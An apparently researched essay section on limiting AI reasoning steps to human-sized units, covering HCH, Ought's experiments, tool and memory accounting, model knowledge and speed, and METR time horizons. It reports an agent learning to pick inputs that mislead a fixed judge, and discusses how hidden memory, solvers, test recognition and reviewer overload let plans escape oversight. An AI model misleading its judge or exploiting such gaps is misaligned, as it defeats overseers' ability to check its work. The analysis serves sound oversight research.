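A very small input can be enough, then, if something that has seen everything selects it. But the selection also carries information. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so the choice can convey nearly 16 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Much of the answer could reach the judge through the choice of cells, regardless of what they contain.

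An agent that is good at choosing what a judge reads can also mislead it. In one set of runs, an agent announced an answer and then picked the cells that made a fixed judge most confident in it. As the agent got better at choosing, its announced answers became less accurate on all six versions of the image sets, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. Adding an opposing agent prevented this decline, but the result was barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random cells. A judge trained on chosen cells did well, identifying 95.8% of the digits when a single agent chose. A limit on how much a step reads is therefore little evidence of safety unless the specification also covers who picks the material.

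### Limits that working systems can use

Hardly any practical task could be done with a limit of seven words. The simplest looser limit is to give every model call a fresh context containing only its instructions, its question and some selected material. Otherwise the context grows with the conversation, and if each exchange adds 500 tokens, the fortieth call reads 20,000. Fresh contexts have the same drawback that Relay's players faced, because every call needs a briefing. Any memory kept between calls can also undo the limit.

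A developer can also cap the length of the input. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reads about 3,300 tokens in ten minutes, which is a third of one per cent of a million-token window. The cap has to count everything that reaches the model, including search results and its own chain of thought. Otherwise, a call that starts with 3,300 tokens and writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning ends up reading ten times its limit. An input cap does not limit what the model absorbed in training. Even 3,300 tokens can carry about 58,000 bits, nearly 600 times Christiano's upper figure. An ordinary cap can therefore support the claim that a step reads no more than a person would, but it allows too many possible inputs to support the claim that someone has tested them all.

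Summaries keep later steps short. One call reads the full trial report and writes a 200-word summary for the next. The summarising call is still a high-bandwidth step, and like the agent choosing image cells, it controls what information the others get. If it leaves out that all the participants had severe anaemia, no later step that reads only the summary will catch the omission. Letting later steps request passages from the original helps, as does having a second call summarise the report independently. A controller can also use the sealed-message method, sending the report on to a checker without reading it.

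### Whether a shorter context is more human

Moderate limits may make a model more human-like in some respects. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (Kuribayashi et al., 2022) compared how hard each word was for a model to predict with how people read the same text. Restricting the model's access to earlier words improved the match. The study used much older models and concerned reading effort, so it is only weak evidence about reasoning.

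In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models classic psychological tests of memory and attention and compared the scores with published human results.

| Test | Six models | Typical people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | about 0% (most manage about 7 digits) |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | about 0% (most manage about 5 digits) |
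| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one three places back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Respond to a middle letter, ignoring conflicting neighbours | about 40–60% | about 95% |
| Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning | 12–32% | 77% |

The models stored information well but were bad at selecting what mattered and updating it. Much of the gap in memory scores comes from a difference in aids, because the people saw each item only briefly, while the models had the text in their input throughout. A person with the 50 digits on paper could repeat them too, so the gap shrinks if the specification lets the reference human keep the page.

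The gap in control is harder to dismiss. In the card test, the models' input included every earlier answer and its feedback, yet they still did far worse than people. Written reasoning raised one model's score on the middle-letter test from 47% to 91%, but the best score by a reasoning model on the card test was 53%. Some of these models reached a limit of 30,000 tokens without making a choice that people make in seconds.

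The details are less certain. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported scores of 27–44% on card sorting for the same six models. In that version, 31–50% of all answers followed the old rule, the typical human mistake, compared with 2–9% in the later one. The type of error seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may well sort cards better.

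De Langis and colleagues found that all six models became less accurate at sorting cards as the dialogue went on, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.51. In this test, a long history is full of feedback about rules that no longer apply. One version of the instructions included advice to ignore everything but the most recent messages, along with other advice on strategy. It raised Llama-3.1-70B from 31% to 50% but did not help the smaller Llama model. The researchers didn't test a fresh context containing only the last few turns, which would remove the stale feedback whether or not a model could follow such advice.

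## Limiting tools, memory and delegation

A model call limited to reading 3,300 tokens can still draw on a whole library if it has a search engine and another model to summarise the results. Similarly, a statistician with an assistant will get through more trials in ten minutes than one working alone, so "ten minutes of human thought" has no definite size unless we specify which aids the person has.

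A fair comparison needs *matched conditions*, meaning that the model and the reference human have the same aids. Designers have disagreed about which aids to include. *Epistemology of HCH* quotes an early definition by Christiano that gives the person a few days and all the "normal tools", including programming, experiments and conversation. The person can also question an oracle, which answers as the person would after the same process. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with a worker who has 15 minutes and no aids, then adds aids one at a time.

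### From scratch paper to another model

Most people can't work out 351 × 5,019 in their heads, but can do it on paper in a minute or two. A model's chain of thought serves as its scratch paper, and makes a much bigger difference, because without it each token of the answer has to come straight from a forward pass. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about 530 tokens of notes in ten minutes, while a model running at 50 tokens a second produces 30,000. To match their conditions, the developer has to cap the model's tokens as well as give both of them paper. A cap of 530 would be too strict, though, because people leave much of their thinking unwritten.

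A calculator might save the statistician two of her ten minutes when she checks the percentages in an iron trial. It saves the model some tokens and prevents mistakes with long numbers. A calculator is easy to match for the two of them because the user has to choose every operation.

With a medical handbook, she could look up the normal range for ferritin (a protein that stores iron) and the definition of an unfamiliar statistical test. Both were probably in the model's training data, so the handbook would mainly improve its accuracy.

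Web search enlarges a step much more. She might skim three or four pages in the time. A model could run 40 searches in one call and read a thousand words from each, which would take her 160 minutes. Search can also turn up a review that pools every trial of iron for fatigue, in which case the step draws on months of somebody else's work. Ought would let workers query Google and Wikipedia, as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time spent on the problem.

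Code execution mostly helps people who can program. A good programmer might write and test 30 lines in ten minutes, and a loop in those lines can run a billion times. A model can write the same lines in seconds, then correct and rerun them a dozen times. A reviewer can at least read the program, but the program can also save files or contact other machines, which gives the step memory and perhaps further help.

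A *solver* is software that takes a formal description of a problem, such as the constraints on a timetable, and searches for a solution. A trained person could spend all ten minutes describing a small problem formally, whereas a model can do it almost at once. Solvers are a particular safety concern because they can do the planning that a short step is supposed to leave little room for. Even in a call too short to work out a plan, a model could write down a goal and pass it to a solver.

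The largest aid a model can have is another model. A person who consults a human assistant gains what the assistant can do in the ten minutes. A model may gain far more, because its helper can work much faster than a person, use tools or consult a third model. The token cap on the original call is then a very poor measure of how much thinking went into the answer.

A model that makes 40 searches and a person who makes four would both count as having "web search", so matching their conditions requires quotas as well as a list of permitted tools. A developer could watch statisticians work for ten minutes with a search engine, count their queries and the words they read, and give the model about the same limits.

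### Copies that keep talking

In plain HCH, Hugh sends a copy of himself a question in words, gets an answer in words and never hears from that copy again. Christiano later described *strong HCH*, which adds two aids: Hugh can continue the conversation with a copy, and messages can contain references to unopened material of any size, as in meta-execution. (Plain HCH is now often called *weak HCH* for this reason.)

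Suppose Hugh asks a copy which iron trial has the best randomisation, and the copy chooses trial seven. In strong HCH, he can then ask that copy what was wrong with trial three, and it will remember having read the report. He can also put another copy in touch with it. In Ought's account, every message creates a new version of the copy and keeps the old one, so Hugh can go back to the copy as it was before he mentioned trial three and ask it something else.

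The two additions have opposite effects on the size of a step. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* shows that references can make steps smaller, using the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each copy of Hugh carries out one operation of the machine. In the post's construction for plain HCH, a copy has to write out the whole tape when it asks the next copy to continue. With references, the copy looks at one symbol, changes it, and passes on references to the parts of the tape on either side, so its job stays equally short however long the tape gets.

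With this construction, strong HCH can decide any question that a computer program could decide in finite time. A sequel, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves the weaker result that plain HCH can solve at least the problems a computer could solve in exponential time. Both results assume perfectly trained models and a person who can do any task whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its length. A commenter on the earlier post objected that real people can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although this task is easy by that standard. Like Elkins's lambda calculus demonstration, the proofs don't show whether anyone could divide up a real research problem in ten-minute sittings.

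Continuing a conversation makes steps larger. If Hugh sends one copy 100 messages and each reply takes ten minutes, the copy will have thought for nearly 17 hours. He might not divide the problem at all, since he could tell the same copy to carry on. The system would then be one copy thinking for a long time in short, supervised stretches.

Ought faced this problem when considering how real workers could stand in for the copies. Nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it later, so Ought's solution was to give each message to a different worker, who sees the written record of the conversation so far. Anything the previous worker thought but didn't write down is lost.

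### Memory kept between calls

A developer can also test a model's memory by changing workers in this way, giving a fresh copy of the model only the notes from earlier calls. If the work continues about as well as before, the notes probably hold most of the information it needs. If it goes much worse, something other than the notes was carrying information from call to call.

Readable notes let a reviewer see what information a given call had, correct a mistake in it and rerun the later calls. But as with human sittings, the notes can grow until reading them takes up the whole time budget, and a plan can spread from call to call through hints in the notes.

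Ought describes a way to keep a large memory while keeping each worker's contribution small. All the questions and answers stay open to revision, and each worker makes one small improvement to one of them. When an answer changes, the software marks the work that depends on it as out of date, and someone looks at it again. This makes early mistakes easier to repair than in plain HCH, where an answer is final once a copy sends it. The drawback is that a program has to choose which piece of work comes next, because no worker sees enough to decide.

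Stored internal states are much harder to check. A developer could save a model's internal vectors at the end of one call and load them at the start of the next, leaving a reviewer nothing to read in between. Thirty ten-minute calls joined in this way are effectively one five-hour step, with room for a plan that would not fit into any of them alone. (Counting the depth of such a chain needs its own method.)

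Stored vectors don't cause this problem if the software can recompute them from text it still has. Software often keeps such vectors just to avoid processing the same text twice. They become a hidden memory if the developer deletes the text but keeps the vectors. Further training on past calls also creates a memory that nobody can read, since its effects are spread through the weights.

### Bounded tasks instead of bounded thinkers

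The engineer Eric Drexler would limit the job an AI system does, without requiring its thinking to be human-sized. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Such a system differs from an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Drexler described existing AI systems in much the same terms in an earlier talk, reproduced in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018).

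A service can stay within these bounds and still far exceed human ability. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that he thinks could become superintelligent. Such a service might translate a thousand pages in a minute, drawing on more knowledge than any human translator has, and then stop. He argues, plausibly, that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. But a narrow task doesn't limit how much the system plans while performing it, or give people reason to expect that it will fail as a person would. Showing that a service is bounded therefore doesn't show that its reasoning steps are human-sized.

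Drexler also argues that restricting the information and resources that cross a system's boundary constrains what the system can do, which is a reason to limit tools. But he argues too that supplying a capability from outside can constrain the capabilities inside, which is a reason to provide tools. For instance, a model trained with a calculator has less need to learn long multiplication, so more of its arithmetic takes place where people can check it, even though the calculator lets the step do more.

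### Two ways to count a tool call

Suppose a developer says that a call does no more than a medical statistician could do in ten minutes. The call receives the iron question, searches an index for trials, has a helper model assess six of them, and pools the results with a statistics program. The table gives invented but reasonable figures, in minutes of human work. The last column shows the time a person would need to do the tool's work by hand.

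| Part of the job | Asking and using the reply | The tool's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the question and write the answer | 4 | 0 |
| Search the index | 2 | 30 |
| Get six trials assessed by the helper | 3 | 60 |
| Pool the results | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 10 | 135 |

The step takes ten minutes if the developer treats tools as outside the system, which makes the claim true. Counting tool use as part of the step raises the total to 145 minutes and makes the claim badly wrong.

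If tool use doesn't count towards the limit on a reasoning step, the limit is easy to evade, because training that rewards correct answers under a tight token cap will favour calls that delegate the thinking. But if all tool use counts, developers would have to count a sum on a calculator as if someone had done it by hand, which gives them a reason to take the calculator away. The model might then do the sum within its forward passes, where nobody can check it. There is also less reason to count an index search, which leaves very little room for a hidden goal even if it replaces half an hour in a library.

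Giving the statistician the same index and statistics program as the model settles part of the dispute. The 75 minutes attributed to those tools drop out of the comparison, leaving ten minutes for the call and 60 for the helper. The developer could also give her a human assistant who does an hour's work, but the reference would then be a small team rather than one person.

It is better to treat each request to the helper as a separate step with its own ten-minute limit, as HCH suggests. All seven steps can then meet the limit, as long as people can read what passes between them. The developer should also state the total, because it grows quickly with further delegation. If each of the six assessments could consult six more copies, and each of those another six, the system would run 259 steps and do about 43 hours of work.

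A shared budget like Mosaic's would control this, and Ought would also have workers return any budget they don't use. With 70 minutes in total, the top call could keep ten and give ten to each assessment. An assessor who wanted more help would have to take the time for it from those ten minutes.

A time limit also needs a rule for waiting. If Hugh's clock keeps running while his copies work, the whole tree has to finish within his ten minutes. If the clock stops, he can keep thinking while he waits without using any of those minutes. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new worker continue from the notes on the page when the reply arrives. A model usually computes nothing while it waits, so stopping its clock gives it no extra thinking time.

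Ought's experiments with Mosaic also exempted some participants from the limits. To save time, Ought added *oracles*, who had full background information and unlimited budgets. They directly answered subquestions that seemed to provide little evidence about whether the work could be split up. This makes sense in an exploratory experiment, but in a system meant to consist of small steps, an oracle's answer would be a large step, and leaving the oracle's work out of the count would hide that.

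A reasonable compromise is to leave calculators, indexes and fixed statistical routines out of the step count, give the reference human the same tools, and log every request and reply. Helper models should count as further steps. Code that the model writes falls between these two categories, since a short program that averages six numbers is little more than a calculator, while a long one can contain a search for plans. A reviewer can read the program and cap its running time. A solver is harder to classify because its search produces no reasoning in words. The safest course is to restrict the goals it accepts, using the same permission system that controls the other tools.

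## Whether superhuman knowledge and speed already break the comparison

A developer can remove the search engine and helper models from a step, but the step still draws on everything the model learned in training. Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while models such as Llama 3 train on as many as 15 trillion. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 114,000 years to read that many. A medical statistician who reads for two hours a day over 20 years adds some 220 million words to her childhood total, but the model has still trained on nearly 50,000 times as many.

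A model's superhuman knowledge is a serious objection to all the limits discussed so far, because none of them reduces what the model knows. A call that reads one page and writes one word may draw on a Finnish dissertation, a rare side effect and a 1987 retraction notice. No reference human could do the same, even in a year. On this view, no step a large model takes, however short, has ever met the limit of "no more than a person could do in ten minutes".

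Models do know more than any person, but whether that defeats the comparison depends on its purpose. The safety argument holds only if steps leave little room for a hidden plan and fail in familiar ways. Recalling an obscure fact doesn't create room for a plan. But a reviewer may be unable to follow a step that relies on such facts, and a recalled conclusion can replace thinking that would have taken a person months.

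### Guessing the next word

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text. In 2022, three researchers connected with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested people on the same task. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, describes a game in which players saw the beginning of a random web document, guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it.

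Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. GPT-3, then a leading model, got 49% on the same material. A model with only 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat every player except one, who had made just 70 guesses. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven players who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

In a second test, people saw two possible tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. They did worse than a two-layer toy model. This result is less reliable, because people are bad at stating probabilities and some participants found the scoring rules confusing.

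Several readers objected that the token-guessing test was unfair because nobody spends years practising it, as the people AlphaGo beat had practised Go. One commenter argued that the brain predicts language constantly, but that players had no practice at turning those predictions into answers on a website. Another replied that this objection would discredit any contest between people and machines, since AlphaGo never had to recognise a board or move the stones either.

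Another objection matters more for bounding a step. Much of the score depends on guessing which of several equivalent phrasings a writer chose, and people have little reason to be good at that. Buck and colleagues largely agree, noting that a small version of GPT-2 predicts tokens better than people do but writes much worse text. A superhuman prediction score therefore doesn't imply superhuman thinking about what a text means. It does show that even a small and rather incompetent model can have a lot of knowledge about text that its reviewers lack, so choosing a weaker model doesn't guarantee a human-like one.

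### Reading times

Psychologists can compare people's predictions with a model's less artificially by using reading speed, because people slow down at words they don't expect. A model's *surprisal* at a word is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave the word before seeing it. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. If a model predicts as people do, its surprisal should be high where readers slow down.

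Until about 2021, studies found that models that were better at predicting text also matched reading times better, but then the relationship reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The human data came from 181 people who read ten stories by pressing a key for each new word, and from ten people whose eyes were tracked by a camera as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In all three families, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and each larger one improved it less.

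The larger models' errors were mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives, where people slowed down more than the models' surprisal suggested. On these words, the largest model in a family typically had an average surprisal more than two bits lower than the smallest model's, so it gave a typical word at least four times the probability.

Oh and Linzen blame the amount of training data, the models' memory of it, and their memory for the text in front of them. In one of their examples, 41 people tried to complete the sentence "Two days later, the British astronomer Richard". Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the surnames of astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington. A model can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, and when a passage repeats, it may predict the second copy almost perfectly. People can't. Nor does a model have as much trouble as people with a sentence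 like "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", in which readers lose track of who ate the malt. (The 2025 preprint says it was the cat. The 2026 journal version corrects this to the rat.)

It isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from the data. Oh and Schuler found that models from a family trained on about 180 billion tokens generally matched readers better than models of similar size trained on about 15 billion, the opposite of what we would expect if the mismatch came simply from too much reading. A later study by the same pair found the best match at about two billion training tokens, which is far less than mainstream models use but still roughly 15 times the child's 100 million words. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most studies used ordinary texts and never varied what readers knew. They propose measuring how fast people read sentences about real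 people and places, then asking the same people which facts they already knew.

These studies are good evidence that the knowledge gap affects even the smallest unit, a single forward pass. They say much less about whether a model call judges an iron trial as a statistician would, because two readers can find different words surprising and still check the same things. (Tests of a model's internal methods bear on that more directly.)

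### Making a model know less

Oh and Linzen want models that make better stand-ins for human readers, and some of their proposals could also make a model's reasoning step more comparable to a person's.

The simplest way to limit a model's knowledge is to train it on less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits entrants to 100 million words, about 40% of which are speech to children or text written for children. These models learn a good deal of grammar. Nobody knows yet whether this training also gives them human-like memory, and a model trained only on a 12-year-old's reading would probably be no use for assessing medical trials. People learn far more from each word than current models do, so training a model on as many words as a person encounters doesn't give it the same level of skill.

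Another approach is to change what training rewards. Training currently gives a model no credit for predicting "Orlando" when the text says Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. A person who doesn't know the answer still expects some American city, and an objective that gave partial credit for similar words would encourage the same vagueness in a model. Developers could also flatten a model's probabilities after training, which improves the match with reading times. But flattening is nearly useless for bounding a step, because it makes the output look less certain without removing any knowledge.

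Editing methods can remove or change particular facts inside a trained model, so in principle a developer could remove whatever the reference human doesn't know. The developer would first have to list that knowledge, and the list would be enormous for a model trained on trillions of words. Oh and Linzen also leave open whether researchers can erase knowledge without badly distorting the rest of the model.

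They suggest weakening memory for context by making earlier words fade or interfere with one another, or by returning to recurrent networks, which have to compress all earlier text into a fixed-size representation. Fading memory is related to the context limits that improved the match with human readers in earlier experiments.

In the journal version, training a model on biology and physics textbooks made it better at predicting how people with expertise in those fields read, but too much of the same training made it worse again. So developers who want a particular expert as the reference can move a model's knowledge towards that expert's, at least for reading, though they can overshoot.

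### What a library, more time or a panel can restore

If the comparison has to include the model's knowledge, the alternative is to give the reference human more help. How well this works depends on what the model's extra knowledge contributes to the step.

| What the model brings | With a library | With more time that day | With a panel of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that a person could look up | Mostly restores the comparison | Needed for the searching | Helps find obscure facts |
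| Pattern recognition that takes years to learn | Helps little | Helps little | Restores it where some person has the skill |
| Links between fields that no one person knows | Helps if she knows what to look for | Helps somewhat | Restores it for a few fields at a time |

Facts are the easiest case. If the model recalls 20 facts about iron metabolism and the statistician needs a minute to look up each one, her ten-minute sitting becomes half an hour. The developer should then describe the step as half an hour with a library. A reviewer can look up the same facts, so the step stays easy to check. However, the statistician only looks for facts she has some reason to suspect exist, so she won't search for a retraction notice if nothing about the trial seems odd.

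Access to a library and extra time don't give a person fluent recognition. An experienced haematologist may glance at a table of blood counts and suspect thalassaemia, an inherited condition that can look like iron deficiency. A statistician who reads the haematologist's rule in the library that morning still won't notice the pattern in an unfamiliar table, and having the afternoon as well won't make up for years of practice. The reference human for this step should therefore be a haematologist.

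For some skills, no reference human can match the model. Nobody in the next-word game came near GPT-3's 49%, so choosing a better reference human wouldn't have closed that gap. Skill at guessing word choice might let a model recognise who wrote an instruction, or that the instruction is part of a test, and a reviewer could easily miss this. When recognition affects the answer, a developer can at least require the model to give a reason that someone else can check, such as small red blood cells combined with a high cell count.

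The objection is strongest for links between fields. Ferritin, the protein used to measure iron stores, also rises during an infection. A badly randomised trial might recruit most of its treated group in the rainy season and most of its control group in the dry season. A statistician might notice the dates, a local doctor would know that malaria peaks in the rains, and a haematologist would know that malaria raises ferritin. Any of them could accept the result when working alone, and as a group they might see that infection explains the rise in ferritin, but only if one of them happens to mention the right fact.

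A panel can't cover many such links. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and a ten-minute conversation between the experts in each pair would take 825 hours in total, without covering any links between three fields. A model can link fields without these conversations. If a step reliably finds unexpected links of this kind, no person or practical panel is a fair reference for it.

However, checking a link is much easier than finding one. Once the model has written that malaria could explain the rise in ferritin, the three experts can each confirm their part in a few minutes. So if the model writes the link down, the comparison still gives a reasonable estimate of the work needed to review it, even though it doesn't describe how the model found the link.

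### Joining facts in one forward pass

A model that could silently join facts from distant fields would be much harder to supervise, but storing the facts doesn't guarantee that a model can join them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can answer "Who is Zinedine's closest friend?" and "When was Thierry born?" but not "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", even though the friend is Thierry. The last question is called *two-hop* because answering it takes two facts in succession. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the share of cases in which a model gets both single facts right but the combination wrong. Researchers first documented this gap in the GPT-3 family, and the 2025 study found it in newer models too.

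Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly which facts had appeared together. When the initial training included no examples of combined facts, the models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The researchers then added examples that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to 76%. For everyone else it stayed at 1–2% with all nine kinds of example. The models failed three-hop questions about both groups. They seem to have learned about particular people rather than how to combine facts in general.

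*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on an eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols. In the birthday example, the lower layers identify the friend as Thierry, and the upper layers then have to find his birthday. But when the model learned the birthday as a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. The upper layers never had to look up a birthday from an internal result, so they can't do it now. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also interprets earlier work as placing the bottleneck at the second fact, and concludes that scale alone does not remove it.

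Results for somewhat larger models vary more. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about the dates and order of events. They counted only questions for which a model had answered every component fact consistently. Without written reasoning, one model made no mistakes on 17 two-fact questions, while another failed on 47% of 19. With six facts, every model they could measure failed at least two-thirds of the time. They tried supplying the facts in the prompt for only one model, and it still usually failed. The paper gives its failure rate as 88.9%, although the breakdown by type of question adds up to 28 failures in 36, or 78%. Either figure suggests that recall is not the only difficulty.

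Test results are harder to interpret when the questions use real facts instead of invented ones. A model may correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without working out the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same documents, so the model may just associate the two. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

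Models can join some facts silently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Fine-tuning on invented facts also differs from ordinary training, where a well-known fact appears in many contexts. The models in these experiments are mostly small by the standards of late 2026, and current ones can probably join many familiar pairs in a single pass, and perhaps longer chains. Still, the evidence suggests that models are much worse at combining facts than at storing them, especially facts that never appeared together in training, as is often the case for facts from distant fields.

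A forward pass can have far more breadth than any person but less depth in this respect. Someone who knows Zinedine's friends can work out the birthday in a second or two by first thinking of Thierry. Recalling facts is only one kind of silent work. The *no-CoT time horizon* (how long humans take on tasks that a model solves with 50% success without writing any reasoning) covers a wider range.

None of this limits a whole model call, which can join many facts by writing each intermediate result and reading it back. Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning cut the failures to between a third and a fifth of their previous level. Relying on written reasoning is fairly good for safety, because an unusual link is then likely to appear in the text. A different design could remove this benefit. Zhang and colleagues ran their model's internal results through the same layers a second time, and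 it then answered the questions it had failed. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* cites work in which more such loops let a model reason to greater depths than it had seen in training. A looped model could combine superhuman breadth with long chains of reasoning that nobody can read.

### Whether speed changes the step

A statistician who spends five minutes reading at 250 words a minute and five minutes typing at 40 reads 1,250 words and writes 200. Model speeds vary with the model and the hardware, but at round figures of 1,000 tokens a second for reading and 50 for writing, a model would read the same 1,250 words in 1.7 seconds and write 200 of its own in 5.3. It would finish in seven seconds, so it could do the job about 86 times in her ten minutes.

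Greater speed doesn't make the step itself larger. If the developer moves the model to a machine a hundred times slower, it still performs the same operations on the same text, and any plan that fits into a step on the fast machine also fits into one on the slow machine. At 50 tokens a second, a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, a fifth of the shortest deliberate act in Newell's table. On the slow machine it takes two seconds, but the extra time doesn't make it more like a human step. Likewise, if Hugh could think 86 times faster, each of his sittings would contain the same thoughts.

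Speed does change the step if the developer limits it by time instead of tokens, because the model can write far more than the statistician in the same ten minutes. Speed also makes it easy to try repeatedly and keep the best result. If the model drafts 86 verdicts on the iron trial in one call and returns the one that scores highest, that verdict comes from a search over 86 sittings, and a reviewer who sees only that verdict will badly underestimate the work behind it. The developer should count every attempt, including the discarded ones.

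Checking the steps is a bigger problem. A model that takes seven seconds a step completes about 12,000 steps a day. Reading the 200 words from each would take 160 hours, or 20 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would have no time to think about the steps or look at what the model had read. One person can read 600 steps in a shift, so if the system had to wait for a single reviewer, it would be idle for 95% of the day.

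Reviewing a sample of the steps takes less time but misses rare failures. If one step in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the day's work contains about 12 bad steps. A reviewer who reads a random 1% has only about an 11% chance of seeing at least one of them, and must then still recognise it. Running more copies of the model also multiplies the reading. Each step can therefore stay within human size while the system produces more steps than its reviewers can inspect.

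## Measuring a step in human working time

To limit a step to ten minutes of human thought, researchers need a way to measure steps in human time. The model's running time doesn't provide this, so they measure a step by what it accomplishes. If a model can do in one step a job that takes a person ten minutes, they count the step as ten minutes long, regardless of how the model did it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure based on this idea, called the *time horizon*. It was developed at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

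### From success rates to minutes

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths and time skilled people on each of them.
2. Run the model on every task several times and record how often it succeeds. To measure a single forward pass, block written reasoning so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success against the logarithm of the human time.
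4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon, and β the steepness of the curve. The model's chance of success is then

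*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

This is easier to use as odds, which are (*h*/*t*)ᵝ. With a slope of 1, the odds are *h*/*t*, so a model with a ten-minute horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a task that takes a person two and a half minutes. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1 and 0.8. A shallower slope makes the gap between the two horizons much wider. The table shows both cases for a model whose 50% horizon is ten minutes.

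| Chance of success | Human time, slope of 1 | Human time, slope of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% | 2.5 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5% | 3.2 hours | 35 hours |

The upper rows show how short a task must be before the model usually gets it right, which matters to people who want to rely on it. Someone enforcing a limit on step size needs the lower rows. With a slope of 1, a model with a ten-minute horizon still succeeds on one in five tasks that take a person 40 minutes, so the horizon alone doesn't establish that every step does at most ten minutes of human work.

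A model's successes also cluster on particular tasks. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 20% success rate on 40-minute tasks may likewise mean that a model can do some of them every time.

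The human times are less reliable than they look. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts only, so successes in 5, 10 and 20 minutes give a time of ten minutes. A "ten-minute task" is therefore one that took an average of ten minutes among people who succeeded. On the longer task sets, which start at about a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later, larger set and relied on an expert's value instead.

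The choice of reference human matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to treat its times as those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. A developer who wants to compare a model with medical statisticians would have to time people in that profession.

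### One forward pass with no written reasoning

METR's tests set a generous limit on how much a model can write. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied the method to models that had to answer without a chain of thought. On easy mathematics problems, he found a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The human times were the model's own estimates, so errors in them would directly affect the result.

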